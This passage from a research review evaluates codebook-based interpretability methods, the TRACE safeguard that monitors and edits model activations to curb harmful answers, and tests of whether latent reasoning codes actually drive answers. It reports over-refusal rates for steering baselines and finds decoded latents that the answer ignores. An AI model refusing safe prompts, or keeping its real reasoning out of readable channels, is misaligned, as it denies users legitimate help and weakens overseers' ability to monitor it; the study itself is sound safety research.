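To test a concept, Garg and colleagues first use Layer Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, to find the word that contributed most to the model's prediction. They look up the word's code and remove the code's direction from a vector that represents the whole text, using the same kind of projection as in the bracket experiments. For example, removing the direction of (1,1) from (3,1) leaves (1,−1). They then give the altered vector to a probe trained to predict the correct label from unaltered vectors, and measure how far its accuracy falls. As controls, they remove a random direction or the direction of another code in use.

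| Model and task | Nothing removed | The word's code | Another code in use | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen, news topics | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 88.8% |

The headline result, a 93.2% drop in accuracy, comes from the first row. It is the largest of 12 results, and the smallest is a 1.6% drop for LLaMA on news topics. CLVQ-VAE lowered accuracy the most in five of the 12 settings, and the next best method, hierarchical clustering of the activations, did so in three. The headline result used two layers, but a codebook fitted to a single layer lowered accuracy almost as much, by 92.8%.

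The word's own code did more damage than another code in eight of the nine settings where Garg and colleagues ran that control. But they favoured control codes far from the word's code, which makes the control easier to beat.

The 5.9% accuracy is also strange if the procedure removes information. Film reviews have only two labels, so a probe with no information about sentiment should be right about half the time. Reversing the answers of a probe that is right 5.9% of the time would give 94% accuracy, so the altered vectors must still contain the sentiment, but on the wrong side of the probe's boundary.

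This could happen if, for example, every text vector had a large first number that all texts share and a small second number whose sign gives the sentiment. If a positive review is (10, 1) and the code for its most important word is (10, 2), removing the code's direction from the review leaves about (0.2, −1.0), which the probe classifies as negative. Likewise, a negative review at (10, −1) with the code (10, −2) would flip to positive.

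This mechanism is a guess, but two other results fit it. RoBERTa's codes for film reviews share much of their direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75. When Garg and colleagues tried the procedure on layers 4 and 8, the removal raised the probe's accuracy from 54% to 71%. Since removing a direction can't add information about sentiment, the gain may have come from moving vectors across a badly placed boundary.

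More importantly for a causal test, the language model never receives the altered vector. The result shows that the codes align with directions a probe can use to separate the labels, which is evidence about what the activations contain. The link to the model's computation is even weaker for LLaMA and Qwen, because the altered vector is an average over all the tokens in the text. Those models don't compute such an average at any position, so no later layer could use it.

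To test whether the model itself uses the concept, an experimenter would put the altered vector back at layer 8 and run the remaining layers. The prediction might barely change, because ordinary words seem to carry the sentiment of the whole review by layer 8, and later attention heads could recover it from them. In RoBERTa, for example, the word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative review and a different one in a positive review. Of the words with the first code, 91% come from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second come from positive reviews.

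In a study with human readers, fourteen people looked at word clouds of words that shared a code and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from clustering. The study used only 19 reviews, and since the readers mostly agreed with each other, the gap amounts to about five reviews. The result suggests that the codes group words in a way people can connect with the model's predictions, but the study also doesn't test whether the model itself uses the concepts.

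### Removing a concept just before the readout

In a later method, the same four researchers worked closer to the model's output. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, fit a codebook of 400 codes to the last layer of a frozen model by training an autoencoder to reconstruct that layer from the codes alone. After training, they average the encoder's outputs for each code and treat the average as the concept's direction.

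They remove this direction from the vector that leads to the model's decision, which is the vector for a special classification token in BERT and RoBERTa and for the final token in LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. They describe the result as a change in the model's output and measure how much the prediction's confidence changes. They compare their method with K-means and with the hierarchical clustering used in the earlier study.

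| Model and task | Codebook | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, news topics | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| LLaMA, toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

The codebook produced the largest change in seven of 12 settings. Its advantage is clearest on LLaMA, where all the effects are small. On RoBERTa, the three methods are nearly tied. The codebook's practical advantage is lower memory use. For 500,000 tokens, it needed about 2.5 gigabytes, while K-means needed 17.5. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed with more.

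This test is more relevant to the model than one based on a separate probe, but it has the same limit as state forcing on the hidden Markov models, because only the final readout follows the last layer. The method takes a direction from the encoder's output and removes it from the model's own activation, so it also assumes that directions mean the same thing before and after the encoder. This assumption is more reasonable because Yu and colleagues designed the encoder to stay close to the original activations.

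They treat a larger change as a sign of a more faithful concept, but a direction can also have a large effect because it contains unrelated information. The average of many activations includes whatever they share, and removing that could disturb any prediction. In RoBERTa, removing the assigned concept changed 87.5% of predictions about news topics. Choosing among the four topics at random would change about 75%, so here too the removal seems to push the model towards wrong answers rather than leave it without an answer.

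The comparison with sparse autoencoders depends heavily on the method of removal. On toxic comments with Qwen3.5-2B, removing a codebook concept changed confidence by 0.304. Removing the average activation for the strongest sparse autoencoder feature changed it by only 0.093, but setting the five strongest features to zero changed it by 0.327. None of these figures measures whether the output moved in the direction a causal hypothesis would predict, for example from "toxic" to "not toxic".

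### Editing activations while the model writes

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also by the same four researchers, does write changes back into the model. It is a safeguard that monitors a language model as it generates text and alters the model's activations when they match a pattern associated with harmful answers. The language models are Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and InternLM3-8B-Instruct, all frozen. In Qwen, the codebook has 800 codes and is trained to predict layer 24 from layer 20. TRACE's decoder receives only the codes, unlike CLVQ-VAE's.

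The codebook also learns from safety labels. One term in its training loss pushes tokens from harmful answers and tokens from safe answers towards different codes, with five times the weight of the reconstruction term. TRACE therefore gives up part of the protection that comes from training a codebook independently of the experimenter's hypothesis. This is reasonable in a safeguard, but a division between harmful and safe codes is then weak evidence that the same division exists in the model.

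Each code receives a harmfulness score based on the training answers in which it appears. If $N$ answers contain the code, $H$ of them are harmful and $r$ is the overall rate of harmful answers, the smoothed rate for the code is

$$p = \frac{H + 10r}{N + 10}.$$

For a code with $p$ above $r$, the score is $s = (p - r)/(1 - r)$. Suppose a third of all answers are harmful, and a code appears in 40 answers, 30 of them harmful. Then $p$ is 2/3 and the score is 0.5. TRACE treats codes with positive scores as harmful.

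TRACE pairs every harmful code with the benign code whose average activation is closest. When a new token's activation matches a harmful code, TRACE rotates the activation towards the difference between the two averages without changing its length. A strength setting and the code's score determine how far it turns. With a strength of 0.75, a code whose score is half the highest score and an angle of 90 degrees, the rotation is about 34 degrees. The remaining layers then process the altered activation, which affects the next token.

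This edit is an intervention on the model itself, but it differs from code substitution. It usually keeps most of the original activation and turns it towards a difference between two concepts, not towards the benign concept. At full strength, the most harmful code's activation would keep only its length, and the result might not resemble anything the model normally produces.

Garg and colleagues tested the edits on prompts that the model had originally answered harmfully, and used a standard classifier to judge the new answers. They also counted refusals on prompts that the model had originally answered safely. The table shows the results for prompts from WildGuard, one of their two datasets.

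| Safeguard | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: refusals on safe prompts | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: refusals on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 24.8% | 85.4% | 30.7% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 28.9% | 32.6% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Refusal direction, always added | 0.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| Refusal direction, added for some prompts (CAST) | 27.8% | 49.0% | 70.9% | 42.7% |
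| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% | 59.2% | 31.3% |

TRACE doesn't remove the most harmful answers, but it barely changes how often the models refuse safe prompts. On S-Eval, the other dataset, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 63.4% to 6.2% for Qwen, from 76.6% to 11.0% for Llama and from 79.5% to 24.9% for InternLM. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, the chosen strength missed one of four limits on text quality in validation, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that damaged text could account for part of the drop in harmful answers.

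These effects are large and occur in the original model's output. Neither of the earlier methods demonstrated such effects in generated text. The effects show that the edits as a whole can steer the model, but they are much weaker evidence about any one concept because TRACE makes so many edits. In a separate run of Qwen on WildGuard prompts, TRACE edited 283 of 284 answers to the harmful prompts, an average of 944 times each. It edited about 63% of the tokens in those answers, compared with 11% in answers to safe prompts.

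Most of the edits also have no clear description. After training, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, proposed names for each code based on samples of text. The names were consistent across repeated attempts for 422 of the 796 codes that were common enough to examine. Only 7.9% of edits ran between two named codes. In 79 of the 283 edited answers to harmful prompts, at least one edit went from a code that Gemini classified as harmful to one it classified as benign. The most common such edit moved from a code for instructions on cyberattacks towards one for refusing a request for information.

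Garg and colleagues say that a code's name does not establish that the concept caused a prediction or an edit. To test the cyberattack code, an experimenter could edit only the tokens that match it. If the label is right, the model should then refuse to give instructions for cyberattacks, but its other harmful output should change little. The experimenter could also turn the same activations by the same amount towards an unrelated benign code to check whether the choice of target matters.

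TRACE also has a detector that estimates whether an answer is harmful while the model is still writing it. On Qwen's WildGuard answers, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.837, compared with 0.803 for an earlier detector, Kelp. The detector receives the continuous activation along with information about the code, so its score doesn't show that the codes alone contain enough information to detect harmful answers.

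### Codes used only to measure association

Some researchers use codes to measure what different parts of a model have in common, without changing anything. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead a model prepares its output. They trained small GPT-style transformers, froze them, and fitted VQ-VAEs to blocks of their activations. One code summarises the activations for the whole prompt in every layer except the last. Another summarises the last-layer activation from which the model produces a later token.

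They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information between the two codes is zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. It is 1 bit if each summary has two equally common codes and the pairs always match. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare these values within an experiment and don't treat them as absolute measures of planning.

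In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar. The information that the prompt's code carried about later tokens fell to roughly a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token ahead. In another task, the prompt listed the connections in a small network of numbered points, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Here the information didn't steadily decline. On short paths, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The paper suggests that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

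Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy, none of which shared any points. When the model wrote one correct path, the prompt's code carried more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. With ordinary training, it carried 7.6 times as much for short paths and 1.45 times as much for long ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model keeps alternative answers available.

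They prefer mutual information to probes because their autoencoders, unlike probes, are not trained on the answers the experimenters are looking for. But the autoencoders are also learned networks, and they determine which information survives the compression. If a model always writes its most likely token, the activations for the prompt determine everything it will write. The full activations would therefore contain complete information about every later step, however little the model had planned. If the measured information declines for more distant steps, the decline reflects what the code kept, which may or may not match what the model had worked out in advance.

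The result about alternative paths also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have found both paths and chosen between them, or it may have marked which points connect to the goal. Marking those points would favour both correct paths over the decoy without comparing complete routes.

An intervention could help separate these explanations. After the model has processed the connections but before it writes the path, an experimenter could change the activations that seem to favour one correct path so that they favour the other. If the model had already planned a route, this one early change should make it write the whole alternative path in order. A single code for all the prompt's activations is probably too coarse, because replacing it would also replace the information about the connections. The experimenter would need separate codes for the path choice and the connections.

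## Discrete reasoning steps that the final answer may ignore

The codebooks in the previous section label activations that a frozen model produces anyway. In latent reasoning, a model generates hidden vectors or codes, called latents, as extra steps between reading a question and answering it. Language models usually work through hard problems by writing out their steps, a method called chain of thought, but this is slow. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 81% of a set of grade-school maths problems when it wrote about 127 tokens of working per problem, but only 26% when it answered immediately. Designers of latent reasoners hope to keep some of that gain in accuracy with only a few latents.

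### A vocabulary of reasoning codes

In June 2026, Chang and colleagues published a method that turns these hidden steps into codes. To build a codebook, they rendered about a million written solutions as images and compressed each image into feature vectors, using the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text from images. A quantiser replaced each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes, and a decoder learned to recover the written solution from those codes. They then added the codes to a language model's vocabulary so that the model could produce them as it does words.

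In supervised training, the model learned to continue each question with the codes for its reference solution, followed by the answer. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, it generated its own codes and was rewarded mainly for correct answers. This stage raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 63.3%, while the average number of codes per problem went from 6.3 to 6.5. The bottleneck is very tight, since six codes can carry at most 80 bits.

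The decoder also makes the codes unusually easy to read. In one problem, Tom sells four of his five books and buys 38 new ones. The text decoded from the model's codes contains the steps 5 − 4 = 1 and 1 + 38 = 39, but Tom's name has changed to Sarah by the end. From examples like this, Chang and colleagues conclude that the codes "function as a reliable causal carrier of the computation graph".

Readable codes do not justify that conclusion, because the decoder is in effect a probe. It trains alongside the language model without affecting it, and its text shows only what the codes contain. Another of their examples should have raised doubts. In it, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135, then multiplies that by 12, yet the model gives the correct answer, one year. Chang and colleagues attribute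 the wrong numbers to noise in the decoding, but the model could have worked out the answer from the question without using the codes.

### Replacing, scrambling and deleting the latents

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested this directly in October 2026. They compared the discrete method with Render-of-Thought, an earlier method in which the model generates 32 continuous vectors that resemble the image features of a written solution. Each model generated its latents from the question as usual. The experimenters then changed the latents before the model wrote its answer, leaving the question in place. They did this in four ways:

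- They replaced the latents with those from another problem, which is an interchange intervention.
- They gave every problem the same fixed sequence of latents.
- They replaced the latents with random vectors of matching length.
- They deleted the latents altogether.

In a fifth test, they kept the original latents and removed the question from the answer stage.

| What the answer stage received | Discrete codes | Continuous vectors |
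|---|---|---|
| Everything as usual | 53% | 43% |
| Another problem's latents | 53% | 42% |
| The same latents for every problem | 53% | 43% |
| Random latents | 52% | 1% |
| No latents | 51% | 1% |
| The original latents but no question | 1% | 2% |

Deleting the discrete model's codes lowered its accuracy by only two percentage points, or six of the 300 test problems. The answer must therefore come almost entirely from the question, which the answer stage still receives as input. The codes have a slight influence, since replacing them with codes from another problem changed 7% of answers, but these changes did not affect overall accuracy.

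The continuous model fails differently. It breaks down when the latents are missing or random, but it works with any sequence of latents that it normally produces, including one from an unrelated problem. The latents seem to work as a signal to start answering, and the details of the problem again come from the question.

An experimenter who only deleted the latents would detect the problem in the discrete model but would probably conclude that the continuous model reasons in its latents. Replacing the latents with those from another problem shows that their content doesn't matter in either model, but it can't distinguish a model that ignores its latents from one that only needs them to be present. The fixed sequence, like a constant code, removes all information about the problem while keeping the input familiar. Random vectors also remove that information, but they make the input unfamiliar.

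Readability was also a poor guide to whether the answer used the latents. Wei and colleagues decoded the latents into text and counted how many of the reference solution's arithmetic steps appeared in it. Text from the discrete codes contained 53% of the steps in the solution to the same problem and 13% of the steps in the solution to a different problem. For the continuous vectors, both figures were 1%. So the discrete codes contained information about the solution that the answer stage did not use.

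Gradients would also have been misleading about how much the answer depends on the latents. In the continuous model, replacing the latents with another problem's made almost no difference, even though the gradient of the answer's loss was 1.12 times as large for the latents as for the question. The gradient reflects only how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the vectors.

The training objective permits both failures. For a question $x$, latents $z$, a reference solution $c$ and an answer $y$, Wei and colleagues write the general form of the loss as

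$$-\log p(y \mid x, z) + \lambda\, L_{\text{repr}}(z, c).$$

The first term rewards the correct answer, and the second rewards latents that match the reference solution. A model can do well on both even if $p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x, z')$ for any two sets of latents it might produce, because neither term requires the answer to depend on the latents.

If the discrete model's answers hardly depend on its codes, we still need to explain why it does so much better than the same base model trained to answer immediately (48% compared with 26%). Learning to predict the codes may teach the model to calculate intermediate quantities while it reads the question. The answer stage could then use these quantities from the activations at the question's tokens. In that case, the codes would be useful in training but largely redundant afterwards. The five tests don't check this explanation.

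### How far the result reaches

The discrete system in this study is Wei and colleagues' own reimplementation of the supervised version of the June method. Their copy gives the answer stage six pooled codes for every problem, whereas the original model generates a sequence of varying length. It scored 44.0% on the full test set, compared with the published 48.0%. It scored 53% on the 300 problems, which is further from 44.0% than chance would usually produce, so the two evaluations may have differed in other ways. Wei and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because they propose a rival method that uses continuous latents.

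The finding may not apply to the version with reinforcement learning, which is the better model. When Chang and colleagues forced that version to stop after four codes, its average accuracy on four sets of problems fell from 63.2% to 50.8%. This is some evidence that it depends on its codes, but early stopping can't settle the question, because Render-of-Thought also lost accuracy when its latents were missing, even though their content didn't matter. The reward doesn't guarantee that the model uses its codes either, because it doesn't measure whether the model does so. Part of the reward is given for codes whose decoded text leads a second model to the correct answer, but the second model also receives the question. The obvious next step would be to run the replacement test on the version with reinforcement learning.

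Models can ignore continuous latents just as easily in tasks that involve images. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Monet, a model that generates latents while answering questions about pictures. When they replaced every latent with the same vector, accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. The original latents were very similar from one picture to the next, so replacing them removed little content. When the researchers gave Monet only its latents and asked 30 new questions about the same parts of the pictures, it did worse than models that guessed from the question text alone.

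### A latent state that the answer does use

Some latent reasoners do use what they store. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, published in February 2026, studied a small transformer trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to replace written steps with continuous latents. Theirs had three layers and six latents. Its task was a short chain of arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 50 counts:

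$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

The model receives the three inputs and must output $s_3$. To test whether it uses $s_2$, Liang and Pan paired problems with the same last input but different values of $s_2$. For example, the inputs 3, 4, 5 give $s_2 = 13$ and the answer 16, while 7, 2, 5 give $s_2 = 15$ and the answer 26. If the model uses $s_2$, copying an activation from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 16 to 26.

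They copied activations one position at a time. In a separate experiment, they blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to the latents and the markers on either side of them, then restored access to one of these eight positions at a time.

| Position | Copying here gives the donor's answer | Accuracy with access to this position only |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the first latent | 90.1% | 4.9% |
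| First latent | 80.1% | 87% |
| Second latent | 71.5% | 97% |
| Fifth latent | 0.5% | 47% |
| Sixth latent | 0% | 28% |

The early results are strong evidence that the model uses $s_2$, because the answer changes to the value that the hypothesis predicts. The 90.1% figure comes from the marker just before the latents, and the highest figure for a latent is 80.1%. The answer stage gets little directly from the marker, but the model computes all the latents after it, so a change to the marker can spread to all of them.

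Despite the late results, the last latents appear to contain a usable state. A probe could read $s_2$ at all six latents, and the fifth alone supported 47% accuracy. Copying into the fifth latent probably fails because the earlier ones still supply the original value, which is another instance of the redundancy problem.

The model also had access to its three inputs throughout. When Liang and Pan blocked all eight positions, accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the answer stage could not reconstruct $s_2$ from the inputs in time. But the last input, $x_3$, reached the answer by a more direct route. When they corrupted $x_3$, restoring the original activations at the latents repaired none of the answers, whereas restoring them at the answer position after the second layer repaired all of them. The latents in this network are therefore a good place to test $s_2$, but not $x_3$.

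In longer chains, with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values could be read from the latents. Liang and Pan attribute this to steps that lose information. For instance, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the earlier history stops mattering. When the divisor was a prime such as 41, no step lost information this way. The model's accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

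On ordinary problems, answers seem to depend less on any single latent. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent at a time to zero in models trained with CODI or with Coconut, which feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input. On grade-school maths, this changed around 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several of the models. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Changing an early latent often affected a much later latent more than the next one. As with other ablations, these rates could be too low because of redundant copies of the information, or too high because the zeros are unfamiliar to the model.

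### Closing the route past the latents

These experiments suggest that a bottleneck tests a variable only if the same information cannot reach the output by another route. A successful swap can be convincing despite such a bypass, but before trusting a failed swap, the experimenter has to close the bypass or show, as Liang and Pan did by blocking attention, that the network can't use it.

Wei and colleagues propose a training method that blocks the direct route from the question to the answer. They compress each written solution into 32 continuous vectors and train a reader to produce the answer and the solution from those vectors without seeing the question. They then freeze the reader and train a producer to turn the question into vectors that the reader can use. During this second stage, information about the problem can reach the reader only through the vectors.

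In one version, the reader never receives the question, even in use, and this version solved 62.1% of the maths problems. In the other, the model has its own reader, which receives the question in use but went without it for part of its training. That version solved 63.8%, so withholding the question completely lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Withholding it during training also improved accuracy, from 46.8% to 52.2% in an early stage of training.

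Wei and colleagues ran their five tests on the version with access to the question. Normal accuracy on the 300 problems was 64.3%. It fell to 1.4% when they replaced the latents with another problem's, 1.1% with a fixed sequence, 1.7% with random vectors and 0.8% with no latents. When they removed the question but kept the latents, accuracy was still 61.9%. The discrete model showed almost the reverse pattern.

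The results establish that the answer depends on the latents, but not that the latents contain reasoning. All five results would look much the same if the producer worked out the answer immediately and wrote only that into the vectors. To rule this out, Wei and colleagues changed an intermediate quantity. The producer generates its 32 vectors in four blocks of eight, each of which depends on the earlier blocks. They replaced the copy of the second block that the producer reads back with a block from a donor problem, then had the producer regenerate the last two blocks. The reader still received the original first two.

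They chose donors with the same final answer but a different first intermediate quantity. Suppose the steps in the original problem are 2 + 4 = 6 and 6 × 5 = 30, and the steps in the donor are 7 + 3 = 10 and 10 × 3 = 30. If the block carries the intermediate quantity, the producer should now calculate 10 × 5 = 50, which is the answer to neither problem.

| What the experimenters changed | Outcome counted | First 120 problems | Second 120 problems |
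|---|---|---|---|
| Second block, with later blocks generated again | Predicted new answer | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Second block in the reader's input only | Predicted new answer | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Second block, from a donor with the same intermediate quantity but a different answer | Original answer | 87.5% | 82.5% |

This is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy. Copying the donor's final answer would have produced 30, and general damage would rarely have produced 50. The last row matches the result when the experimenters put the original block back in, so the predicted answer appeared nearly as often as the model normally gets these problems right. The controls indicate that the effect works through the later blocks, as it should if the producer is calculating step by step.

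The method still falls well short of written reasoning, which solves 81% of the same problems, and performs about as well as the June method after reinforcement learning. Its latents are continuous, and a block contains more than 10,000 numbers, so replacing a block could transfer other information along with the intermediate quantity. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues combine a codebook with a reader that can't see the question. That combination would let an experimenter replace one code at a time while ensuring that the question could affect the answer only through the codes, although 80 bits would still be more than enough for a model to encode only the answer.
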